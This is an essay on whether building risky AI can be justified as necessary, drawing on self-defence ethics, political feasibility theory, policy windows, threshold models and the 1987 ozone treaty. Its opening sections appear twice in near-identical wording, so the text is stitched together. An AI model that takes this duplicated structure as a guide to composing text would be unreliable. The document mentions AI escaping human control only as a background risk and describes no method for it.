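# Crises, sudden shifts in political feasibility, and the claim that risky AI is necessary

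## Why the case for building risky AI depends on what politics can do

Artificial intelligence (AI) that matched or surpassed people at most intellectual work could do great good, but many researchers think it could also cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control. The *necessity claim* is that building such AI is still justified, because there is no safer way to avert some other grave harm, such as nuclear war or a deliberately started pandemic.

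Less risky alternatives usually exist in principle. Most of them are *political alternatives*, meaning ones that need collective political action, such as a treaty, a negotiated pause in AI development, or publicly funded pandemic defence. People who claim that risky AI is necessary tend to reply that these will not happen in time. But governments have sometimes agreed, within months of a crisis, to measures that seemed unachievable before it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear testing after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If political feasibility can change that fast, a judgment that risky AI is necessary may rest on an estimate of it that is soon out of date.

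Some writers present AI as the way out of a period in which humanity has the means to destroy itself. They start from nuclear weapons. Even a small yearly chance of nuclear war adds up. If it were 1 per cent a year, for example, the chance of at least one war would be about 10 per cent over a decade and 40 per cent over fifty years. Trade and rising wealth seemed to be lowering the yearly chance after the Cold War, but these writers think Russia's war in Ukraine and the return of one-man rule in Moscow and Beijing showed how fragile that progress was. They argue that a superhuman AI could find better political solutions than people can and would have no national interest of its own. They conclude that anyone who wants to ban it should at least propose another way out.

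### The argument in premises

Engineered pandemics make a convenient example, because the alternatives to AI are fairly concrete. Applied to them, the necessity claim has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A grave danger exists without advanced AI. Someone could engineer and release a pathogen that present defences would not stop.
2. Advanced AI would reduce the danger, say by detecting outbreaks early and designing vaccines within days.
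3. Building that AI brings a catastrophic risk of its own.
4. No less risky way of reducing the danger is feasible.
5. Therefore, building the AI is justified.

The same tool can create both the benefit and the risk. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, plans to give vaccine makers, researchers and health officials access to data and biological AI tools through its Pandemic Preparedness Engine. Because the same material could help someone cause harm, CEPI intends to grant access in tiers, with stricter checks on users who want the riskier capabilities. The necessity claim involves larger stakes, because it is a case for AI so capable that its own failure or misuse could be as bad as the pandemic.

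The fourth premise depends on politics. Governments could require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, stockpile good masks, clean the air in public buildings and pay for vaccine factories that stand ready between outbreaks. None of these measures requires an AI that might escape control. Governments could also steer AI development. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023; current version March 2025) argues for blocking the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence and building something else instead. A defender of the necessity claim can grant that all of this would be safer and still argue that governments will not pay for it or will not agree on it.

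Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because a harmful act can be the only way to a good end and still be wrong. *In Defence of Necessity* (Uniacke 2023) illustrates this with an English criminal case of 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, had killed and eaten the cabin boy. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before rescue came, a finding that concerns necessity. The court still rejected the claim that the killing was the lesser evil, which is a matter of proportionality, the comparison of the harm done with the harm averted. An AI project with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would be disproportionate as a defence against a 5 per cent chance of the same outcome, even if no alternative would work.

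### What the necessity condition requires

The necessity condition is best known from the ethics of self-defence. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) lists four conditions for justified defence on which philosophers generally agree: the defender faces an unjustified threat, there is some ground for preferring the defender's interests to the attacker's, the force is proportionate to the threat, and the force is necessary to avert it. On the everyday understanding, force is necessary if no smaller harm would avert the threat. A defender who can save himself either by killing the attacker or by breaking her leg must break her leg.

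Lazar objects that real options differ in how likely they are to work. Suppose that disarming the attacker, which breaks her rib, succeeds with probability 0.5, while shooting her dead succeeds with probability 0.9. Under the everyday rule, the defender must disarm her, and this would be so even if disarming worked only one time in ten. The opposite rule, which lets the defender take the most effective proportionate option, would absurdly let him kill her to raise his chance of survival from 0.85 to 0.9. Lazar therefore compares each option with every less harmful one and asks whether the extra risk it averts justifies the extra risk it inflicts. In his schematic version, one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, and another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second fails because it inflicts five more units of harm than the first but averts only four more.

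This changes what the fourth premise has to say. It cannot simply assert that the alternatives might fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic over some period is 5 per cent. Advanced AI would remove nine-tenths of that danger, or 4.5 percentage points, but would carry a 2 per cent chance of an equally bad catastrophe. A public defence programme would remove 4 points if governments adopted it, and the chance that they will is one half, so its expected benefit is 2 points. AI then averts 2.5 points more than the programme does, at a price of 2 points of new risk, and it passes the test. Now raise the chance of adoption to three-quarters. The programme's expected benefit becomes 3 points, AI's advantage shrinks to 1.5, and the same AI fails. Nothing about the technology has changed. (The sums treat the two courses as exclusive and ignore any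 smaller costs of the programme.)

Lazar judges necessity by the evidence that a reasonable person in the defender's position would have. Shooting an attacker still counts as necessary if the defender could not have been expected to know about a hidden button under the desk that would have raised a barrier between them. Similarly, a treaty that nobody could have foreseen would not prove that an earlier decision to build AI was wrong. But a government making that decision has more time and information than a man at gunpoint. If the available evidence includes sudden political shifts, a reasonable agent has to take them into account.

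The analogy with self-defence is also imperfect because most of the harm in Lazar's examples falls on the attacker, whose interests count for less, whereas an AI catastrophe would fall on people who threaten no one. Lazar thinks we should probably choose an option that spares a bystander, even if another is considerably more likely to succeed. But he gives effectiveness more weight when more lives depend on it, and here the bystanders are also the people AI is supposed to protect. I doubt that this makes the condition any easier to meet.

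## Why the case for building risky AI depends on what politics can do

Artificial intelligence (AI) that matched or surpassed people at most intellectual work could do great good. Many researchers think it could also cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control. The *necessity claim* is that building such AI is still justified because no safer way is available to prevent some other grave harm, such as nuclear war or a deliberate pandemic.

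Less risky options usually exist in principle. Most are *political alternatives*, which require collective political action, such as a treaty, a negotiated pause in AI development, or publicly funded pandemic defence. People who claim that risky AI is necessary tend to reply that governments will not agree to these in time. But governments have sometimes agreed, within months of a crisis, to measures that had seemed infeasible before it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear testing after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If political feasibility can change that quickly, a judgment that risky AI is necessary may rest on an estimate that is soon out of date.

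Some writers present AI as the way out of an age of acute existential risk, a period in which humanity has the means to destroy itself. Their first example is nuclear war, where even a small yearly risk adds up. At a hypothetical 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one war is about 10 per cent over a decade and 40 per cent over fifty years. Trade and rising wealth seemed to be lowering the yearly risk after the Cold War, but in their view Russia's war in Ukraine and the return of one-man rule in Moscow and Beijing showed how fragile that progress was. They argue that a superhuman AI could find better political solutions than people can, and would have no national interest. They conclude that anyone who wants to ban it should at least propose another way to end the danger.

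### The argument in premises

Engineered pandemics make a convenient example, because the alternatives to AI are fairly concrete. Applied to them, the necessity claim has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A grave danger exists without advanced AI. Someone could engineer and release a pathogen that present defences would not stop.
2. Advanced AI would reduce the danger, say by detecting outbreaks early and designing vaccines within days.
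3. Building that AI brings a catastrophic risk of its own.
4. No less risky way of reducing the danger is feasible.
5. Therefore, building the AI is justified.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) plans to give vaccine makers, researchers and health officials access to data and biological AI tools through its Pandemic Preparedness Engine. Because the same data and tools could help someone cause harm, CEPI intends to grant access in tiers, with stricter checks on users who want the riskier capabilities. The stakes are higher for the necessity claim, which is meant to justify AI so capable that its failure or misuse could be as bad as the pandemic.

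The fourth premise depends on politics. Governments could require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, stockpile good masks, clean the air in public buildings and pay to keep vaccine factories ready between outbreaks. None of these measures needs an AI that might escape control. States could also steer AI development itself. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, current version March 2025) argues for blocking the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence and building something else instead. A defender of the necessity claim can grant that all of this would be safer and still say that governments will not pay for it or will not agree on it.

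Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because a harmful act can be the only way to a good end and still be wrong. *In Defence of Necessity* (Uniacke 2023) illustrates this with an English criminal case of 1884, in which two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, killed and ate the cabin boy. On necessity, the jury accepted that the sailors would otherwise have died before rescue came. But the court rejected the claim that the killing was the lesser evil, which is a question of proportionality, or how the harm done compares with the harm averted. An AI project with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would be disproportionate as a defence against a 5 per cent chance of the same outcome, even if every alternative were hopeless.

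### What the necessity condition requires

*Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) lists four conditions that philosophers generally agree justified defence must meet: the defender faces an unjustified threat, there is some ground for preferring the defender's interests to the attacker's, the force is proportionate to the threat, and the force is necessary to avert it. On the everyday understanding, force is necessary if no smaller harm would avert the threat. A defender who can save himself either by killing the attacker or by breaking her leg must break her leg.

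Lazar objects that real options differ in how likely they are to work. Suppose that disarming the attacker, which breaks her rib, succeeds with probability 0.5, while shooting her dead succeeds with probability 0.9. Under the everyday rule, the defender must disarm her, and this would hold even if disarming worked only one time in ten. Letting him take the most effective proportionate option is also absurd, because he could then kill her to raise his chance of survival from 0.85 to 0.9. Lazar therefore compares each option with every less harmful one and asks whether the extra risk it averts justifies the extra risk it inflicts. In his schematic version, one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, and another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second fails because it inflicts five more units of harm than the first but averts only four more.

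This changes what the fourth premise has to establish. Pointing out that the alternatives might fail is no longer enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic over some period is 5 per cent. Advanced AI would remove nine-tenths of that danger, or 4.5 percentage points, but would carry a 2 per cent chance of an equally bad catastrophe. A public defence programme would remove 4 points if governments adopted it, and the chance that they will is one half, so its expected benefit is 2 points. AI then averts 2.5 points more than the programme does, at a price of 2 points of new risk, and it passes the test. Now raise the chance of adoption to three-quarters. The programme's expected benefit becomes 3 points, AI's advantage shrinks to 1.5, and the same AI fails. Nothing about the technology has changed. (The sums treat the two courses as exclusive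 and ignore any smaller costs of the programme.)

Biologists who work on dangerous pathogens already have a simpler rule, which is to choose less risky research when it would be equally beneficial. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes this as an obligation, citing 2022 guidance from the World Health Organization. The rule does not cover cases where the safer option would achieve most but not all of the benefit, which is usually true of political alternatives to AI.

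Lazar judges necessity by the evidence that a reasonable person in the defender's position would have. If a defender had no reason to know that a hidden button under the desk would raise a barrier between him and his attacker, shooting her still counts as necessary. Similarly, a treaty that nobody could have foreseen would not prove that an earlier decision to build AI was wrong. But a government weighing that decision has more time and more evidence than a man under attack. If that evidence includes cases in which politics shifted suddenly, a reasonable agent has to take them into account.

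The analogy with self-defence is imperfect. In most of Lazar's examples, the harm falls on the attacker, whose interests count for less, but an AI catastrophe would harm people who threaten no one. Lazar thinks one should probably choose the option that spares a bystander, even if another option is considerably more likely to succeed. But he also gives effectiveness more weight when more lives depend on it, and here the bystanders are the same people AI is supposed to protect. It is unclear how these considerations balance.

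### What "feasible" means

*Political feasibility* is how likely an agent or group is to bring about a political outcome if it tries, given its circumstances. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) argue that an action is feasible when it has a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying. This distinguishes feasibility from both logical possibility and plain likelihood. No law of logic or nature stops a person without medical training from performing brain surgery successfully, but the surgery isn't feasible because the person would be very unlikely to succeed. A father may be so lazy that he will almost certainly miss his daughter's hockey game on Saturday, but going is still feasible for him because he would get there if he tried.

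Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if people could bring it about. They separate two tests, and Hamlin (2017) quotes their account in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. An outcome fails the binary test if it would breach a *hard constraint*, one that nobody can overcome, such as a law of nature. The scalar test measures how likely an agent is to succeed, given that they try, under *soft constraints*. These are obstacles such as public opinion, existing institutions or rivalry between states, which lower the chance of success and can change. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes the scalar measure as SF(O) = P(O | max A), the probability of an outcome O given the best action available to any agent.

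Neither an AI treaty nor a global vaccine reserve would break a law of nature, so the binary test cannot rule them out. People who call such things infeasible are giving them a low score on the scalar test. Some obstacles fall in between, because they cannot be overcome today but may be later. Lawford-Smith describes time-sensitive hard constraints of this kind, such as the absolute limit of a budget or a workforce. Hamlin's example is a disease that nobody can eradicate because no vaccine exists yet, although research may produce one.

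An outcome's feasibility score also depends on who is trying to achieve it. Lawford-Smith counts other people's motivation among the soft constraints on an agent but excludes the agent's own, since otherwise anyone could escape a duty by being unwilling to perform it. The head of an AI company can therefore cite governments' reluctance as an obstacle to a treaty, but a president cannot cite their own. For the same reason, a government that has never seriously sought an agreement has a weak case for claiming that it must build risky AI.

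The simple conditional account, on which an action is feasible if the agent would succeed by trying, has known difficulties. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot try to rescue a drowning man. He would succeed if he tried, so the rescue is feasible on this account, which many people think is wrong. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, responds to this kind of case by requiring that the agent be able to try. A harder problem for international politics is that "the great powers" may not be an agent at all. Southwood points out that even if every member of a group could do its part, the members might not be able to work together. Whether states can work together is most of the difficulty with AI treaties.

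### Infeasible now and infeasible throughout

A statement about feasibility is incomplete without a time period. Southwood notes that it is more feasible for Australia to close its offshore centres for asylum seekers this year than this week. Lawford-Smith includes the period in her definition, which requires that some agent have a suitable action available within the relevant time. For the claim that risky AI is necessary, that time runs from today to the last date on which people could decide to build the AI and still get the protection it is supposed to give. The fact that the alternative is infeasible today supports the fourth premise only if it stays infeasible until that date.

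A treaty can be much more likely over a decade than in any one year. Suppose that a leading government works for a treaty and has a 5 per cent chance of getting it each year. If each year's chance is independent of the others, the probability of a treaty within ten years is about 40 per cent, even though most people would call a 5 per cent chance infeasible. But the chances may not be independent. If the same obstacle blocks agreement every year, the probability over ten years may be little higher than in one.

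Waiting also carries risks. Uniacke describes a driver with an expired licence who has called an ambulance for a badly injured person and must decide how long to wait before breaking the law and driving to the hospital. She treats this as mainly a matter of predicting how soon the ambulance will come and how fast the patient will get worse. Similarly, a society that postpones risky AI remains exposed to engineered pandemics while it waits. If a rival will finish the same AI next year, a treaty that might arrive in eight years is not an alternative unless the rivalry can be eased first.

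Gilabert argues that agents can have what he calls dynamic duties, which are duties to change their circumstances so that a good outcome becomes achievable later. He thinks people are sometimes more open to deep political change in a crisis. If he is right, someone who relies on the fourth premise should be able to say what they have done to make it false. Agents can also make a good outcome unachievable. Brennan and Southwood discuss a man who has promised to meet a friend at six but instead goes to a cinema more than an hour away. On their view, he can no longer have a duty to arrive on time, but feasibility limits our attitudes to his conduct much less than it limits his duties. A company that lobbied against an AI treaty until the chance for one was gone might be right that no treaty is feasible and still deserve blame for that.

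A *feasibility estimate* is a judgment, made at a given date, of how likely a political alternative is to be achieved. *Discounting* the estimate means giving it less weight in a decision because feasibility may change before the decision has to be final. This can raise or lower the combined estimate, depending on the other evidence used. Suppose experts today put the chance of a treaty within ten years at 10 per cent, and a decision-maker gives half the weight to this figure and half to one based on the record of comparable agreements. The combined estimate is 20 per cent if the second figure is 30 per cent, but 7 per cent if the second figure is 4 per cent. There is dispute over whether history can provide such a figure.

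Some estimates of political feasibility will probably need to be corrected downward. *Feasibility*, a paper on individual and collective action, argues that some requirements that seem feasible, especially collective ones, are not. Gilabert warns of path dependence, in which a step meant to lead to a better arrangement becomes entrenched instead. An agreement must also last, and one that collapses after two years may leave its members worse prepared than before. A crisis could persuade governments to race for AI as easily as to restrain it. In the pandemic example above, the case for building AI fails if the chance that governments adopt the defence programme is above 62.5 per cent. Correcting the original estimate from 50 per cent to 65 would therefore defeat the case, while correcting it to 35 would strengthen it.

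## How a shock can change what is politically possible

Most obstacles to a treaty or a public defence programme are soft constraints. A *shock* is a sudden event or discovery that draws wide attention to a danger, whether or not it does great harm itself. Shocks can loosen these constraints in several ways, each with different limits. For example, a disaster may get wide news coverage without changing the incentives of two rival governments.

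### Attention and the policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon based his account of policy change on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he describes three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem that government should address, often because of a statistic or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, sometimes for years with no prospect of success. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections, changes of government and pressure from interest groups.

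A *policy window* is a short period in which governments can adopt a major change that opponents could previously block. It opens when a new problem or a political change lets someone bring the three streams together. Kingdon calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They may be legislators, officials, lobbyists or academics, and they often have a favourite proposal and are waiting for a suitable problem.

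A shock draws attention to a problem but does not produce a proposal for solving it. Kingdon found that specialists tend to drop ideas that look unworkable, offend their values or seem unlikely to win political approval. Believing that a political alternative to risky AI is infeasible can therefore help make it so. If experts think an AI treaty is infeasible, few of them will draft one, and there may be nothing ready to adopt when a shock creates an opportunity.

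Thomas Birkland studied what he called *focusing events*, which are sudden and rare, do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, affect a particular place or community, and become known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. He compared how Congress responded to different kinds of disaster and found that the response depended heavily on who was ready to use the disaster to press for action. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for preventive measures against earthquakes. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and the debate after them was mostly about relief. Environmental groups took up the issue of oil spills. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil spill liability law, but it passed one in August 1990, 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska.

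Attention can also lead to nothing more than hearings and speeches. Even when it leads to a law, the law may address the last disaster but not the larger danger.

### Long stability and sudden bursts

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why a policy can stay almost the same for decades and then change within a few years. They argued that presidents and legislatures can consider only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of agencies, firms and specialist committees. Members of these groups usually share a favourable view of the policy and have reasons to discount bad news about it. Once enough outsiders take an interest, critics can take the issue to other committees, the courts or state governments, and each move attracts more critics.

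Civil nuclear power in the United States is one of their main examples. A friendly federal agency and congressional committee dominated nuclear policy until about 1970, then lost control of it within a few years. Much of this happened before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the policy was already losing support when the shock came.

Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues also looked for bursts in the federal budget. They divided spending since 1947 into several dozen categories and calculated how much each category changed from year to year. If each change were the sum of many small, independent influences, the changes should roughly form a bell curve. The actual distribution has a much taller peak near zero, fewer moderate changes and more very large ones than a bell curve would. Changes more than four standard deviations from the average occur repeatedly in the real budgets.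 In a bell curve, only about one change in 16,000 would be that far from the average, so a set of 3,000 changes would probably contain none.

They attribute the pattern to friction. When many people must agree before a policy can change, pressure builds up for longer and the eventual change is larger. Later work by the same group supports this, finding the pattern stronger in budgets than in congressional hearings or news coverage, which face fewer hurdles. But part of the pattern could come from combining stable programmes with volatile ones, which would also give a tall peak and fat tails even if no programme ever went from calm to sudden change.

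The budget evidence is little use for predicting when a burst will come or in which direction, since large cuts count as much as large increases. It also comes from a government that has to pass a budget every year, whereas no world body has to decide every year whether to restrain AI, so pressure for a treaty could build for a long time without producing one.

### Hidden support

Sometimes many people already favour a change but are waiting for others to act first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, analysed choices between two options whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others choose each one. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a riot, but he thought the model could also apply to strikes, voting and the spread of new technology.

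Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 join. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would follow, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. As Granovetter points out, newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

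More generally, let r(t) be the share of people acting at step t, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter tried this with thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As he increased the spread, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. The average threshold stayed at 25 throughout.

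In this model, a shock can change the outcome without changing many minds. Lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 increases the second crowd from one participant to 100. Similarly, an AI accident might lead one government to join an agreement after one other government has joined, instead of waiting for two. But the accident would achieve almost nothing if it lowered a threshold that was already low and still left no government willing to join after just one other.

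Real people do not follow exact thresholds, so Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups whose members sometimes act too early or hold back by mistake, with an average error rate of 3 per cent. They drew thresholds from the bell curve at Granovetter's critical point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of groups of 100 reached nearly full participation. With the small errors, practically all of them did so within 25 rounds, because chance actions carried the group past gaps between thresholds. Errors could even start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first. In groups of ten, the outcome was still hard to predict after 100 rounds. The number of governments whose consent matters most for an AI agreement is closer to ten than to a thousand, so one reluctant government could probably still stop a cascade.

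Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) explains why outsiders cannot see them, and his *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the argument to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. His central idea is *preference falsification*, expressing a political preference in public that differs from one's private preference. In his model, people taking a public position consider both its effect on their reputation and the discomfort of misrepresenting their views. The more popular a side is, the more it rewards its supporters. Someone who hates the government may therefore support it in public while the opposition looks weak, and switch once the opposition looks strong enough. Since others are doing the same, nobody knows how many people are close to switching.

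Kuran describes several imaginary societies that look the same from outside because nobody publicly opposes the government. In one, no rumour or demonstration could start a revolution, since any opposition would shrink back to nothing. In another, the opposition would grow to 80 per cent if people came to expect that more than 50 per cent supported it. In a third, an expectation of just over 20 per cent would be enough to bring everyone into opposition. He defines *revolutionary potential* as the possible increase in public opposition minus the increase in expected opposition needed to trigger it, which is 0, 0.3 and 0.8 for the three societies.

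In this model, growing private discontent can prepare a revolution but cannot start one on its own. Either people's expectations of each other or the rewards and penalties for speaking out must also change. Kuran gives much of the credit for Iran's revolution to the Shah's relaxation of press controls and his hesitation over using force. In Petrograd in February 1917, food queues, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and a Women's Day march happened to fill the streets on the same day.

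East Germany in 1989 shows how fast such a process can go. According to the German journal APuZ (2019), 70,000 people demonstrated in Leipzig on 9 October and 500,000 in East Berlin on 4 November. The Wall opened five days later. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp offers a different explanation from Kuran's. Using surveys from 1990, he argues that the protesters overestimated their chances of changing the regime. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann considers the survey data inadequate and thinks that Opp's team overlooked better theories of collective action. If Opp is right, mistaken optimism accounts for part of what Kuran attributes to hidden support. But people surveyed in 1990 already knew that the regime had fallen, so their memory of what they had expected is weak evidence.

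It is also unclear how far the argument extends beyond dictatorships. Kuran returned to it during the Arab uprisings of 2011 in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, published by Project Syndicate. His condition for unforeseen uprisings there is repression that keeps people from stating their preferences openly. Voters in a democracy can tell a pollster that they want AI slowed down. Ministers, diplomats and employees of AI companies may have more to lose by saying so, but any hidden support among them would be very hard to measure.

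### Changed payoffs

A shock can also change what states want to do, even if nobody was hiding anything. Suppose two rival states each choose every year whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table gives one state's payoffs, in invented units. After the shock, both states think it is much more dangerous for both to race, and nothing else changes.

| What the two states do | Payoff before the shock | Payoff after the shock |
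|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 5 | 5 |
| This state restrains alone | −3 | −3 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |

If the states played only once, each would race both before and after the shock, because racing gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. But states deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that each values next year's payoff at half of this year's, and that each will restrain until the other races and then race forever. Permanent restraint gives each state 3 a year, for a discounted total of 6. Before the shock, a state that raced first would get 5 in the first year and 2 in every later year, for a discounted total of 7, so it does better by racing. After the shock, racing first would total 4, so restraint is stable.

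In general, restraint is stable if the weight each state puts on next year's payoff is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from racing alone, R from joint restraint and P from both racing. The shock lowers this minimum from two-thirds to one-third. The shock does not guarantee restraint, because a state that expects its rival to race whatever happens will still race.

The result depends on how quickly each state can detect cheating. If a violation goes unnoticed for two years, the cheating state receives 5 twice before its rival responds, and its total rises from 4 back to 7. The result also depends on what governments conclude from the shock. An accident might convince both states that racing alone is nearly as dangerous as racing together. If that lowered the payoff from racing alone below 3, neither would want to race as long as it trusted the other to hold back. But a shock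 that made the military power of AI more apparent might raise the payoff from racing alone to 9. Cheating would then be worth 8, and restraint would fail even though both states feared a race more than before.

Too much fear of a joint race can also cause problems. If the payoff from racing together fell to −5, a state whose rival was certain to race would do better to give way and accept −3. Each state would then have a reason to convince the other that it would never back down, and the threat to punish cheating by racing forever would be a much weaker deterrent.

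### Fewer vetoes

Emergencies tend to move authority towards presidents, prime ministers and small groups of officials. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens vetoes. Suppose a measure needs the consent of five bodies, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of agreeing. The measure's chance of passing is about 17 per cent. If emergency powers let the government bypass three of the bodies, that chance rises to 49 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

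A shock that weakens vetoes helps most with measures that one government can take alone. A president with emergency powers might be able to order domestic companies to stop training an AI system, but not companies in a rival state. Weaker vetoes also don't help if the person who gains power opposes the measure. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute much of the present deadlock to the preferences of the leading governments. In their view, the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential AI models and training processes.

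A leader who faces fewer vetoes could also use the opportunity to speed up an AI race. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that past crises have often produced some kind of governance, but have not reliably produced good governance.

### Why windows close

Kingdon gives several reasons why policy windows close. Participants may feel that they have dealt with the problem, or they may fail to get action and stop working on it. The event that opened the window may drop out of the news. Officials who cared about the issue may leave their posts. Sometimes no workable proposal is available. Anthony Downs had described a related pattern in 1972, in which public enthusiasm for solving a problem declines once people realise how much the solution will cost.

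The other mechanisms can also reverse. A legislature can handle only a few issues at once, so another crisis may take its attention. Emergency powers expire, or courts and opposition parties begin to resist them. In the game above, if the perceived payoff from racing together rises from −1 back to 2 as memories fade, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Public support may also be less firm than it looks. Some people join a cascade because the winning side has become the safe one, and they may leave as quickly as they joined. Kuran thinks this is why revolutionary governments so often persecute their former allies.

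A weak measure can close a window too. If leaders respond to an AI accident with a voluntary pledge, they can say they have acted, and the pressure for a binding treaty may fade. But a measure can also last long after the window closes. Congress authorised military force within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, with one member voting against, and presidents of both parties relied on that authorisation for more than twenty years. The friction that Baumgartner and Jones describe makes a new law hard to repeal, much as it made the old policy hard to change.

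A political alternative to risky AI therefore has to be feasible only long enough for governments to adopt something durable, such as a treaty with inspections already under way. An agreement in principle that leaves the hard parts for later is much more vulnerable if political conditions change again.

### Forecasting a change that depends on hidden support

Kuran's argument implies that such windows are hard to plan around, because the concealment that makes a sudden change possible also prevents people from seeing it coming. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Lenin told an audience in early 1917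 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion.

Ordinary people did no better at predicting German reunification. A survey series reproduced by the German Historical Institute asked West Germans whether they expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future. In 1983, 7 per cent said yes and 60 per cent said no. In 1989, 23 per cent said yes and 33 per cent said no, and the two states united the following year. The rise suggests that people had noticed signs of change, probably the reforms in the Soviet Union and Poland, but most were still unsure or did not expect unification.

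People who fail to predict an upheaval may still have reasoned well. Granovetter imagines a city where each person joins a riot once a certain share of the crowd is rioting. Exactly 1 per cent of the population has each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and crowds of 100 gather at random. In just over half of these crowds, at most one person riots, because someone needed at the start happens to be missing. A forecaster who knew the city's thresholds could state these odds but could not say which crowd would riot, and real forecasters know much less. Someone who gives each of twenty governments a 5 per cent chance of falling this year should expect one of them to fall, and when it does, the 5 per cent may still have been a reasonable estimate.

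After a revolution, people speak openly about grievances they used to conceal, and historians can build a convincing explanation from them. Kuran thinks this makes the outcome look inevitable in hindsight, when it may have depended on a few accidents. The sociologist Kurzman (2011), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, argues that confusion dominated the experience of the Iranian revolution, and that people acted largely on their best guesses about what others would do. Those guesses could shift quickly and unpredictably. If he is right, even an accurate secret poll of private opinion would not have been enough to forecast the result.

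Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Kuran notes that announcing a high potential for revolution might set one off, or might alarm the government into preventing it. Similarly, a widely reported estimate that an AI treaty has almost no chance could keep out governments that would have joined if many others had.

None of this shows that hidden support for an AI treaty exists. Kuran's first imaginary society has a revolutionary potential of zero and looks as calm as the other two. A government may also hide opposition, praising international cooperation in public with no intention of accepting inspections. A forecaster who learns that preferences are hidden has good reason to be less certain, but needs other evidence to decide whether to raise or lower the estimate.

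## The ozone treaty of 1987

On 16 September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal adopted a treaty to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol has become a standard example of a shock making cooperation possible, because it came 28 months after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) cites it as proof that swift action is sometimes possible. But the treaty came thirteen years after two chemists first warned of the danger. How fast cooperation became feasible depends on whether one counts from the warning or from the report of the hole, and on whether the hole was the cause.

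### From a hypothesis to a stalemate

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, and are cheap to make. From the 1930s, manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, argued that the stability of CFCs made them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

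Americans reacted quickly. Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. He thinks they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans caused little hardship. In 1978, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential uses. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, fought the restrictions and called the theory speculative, but promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

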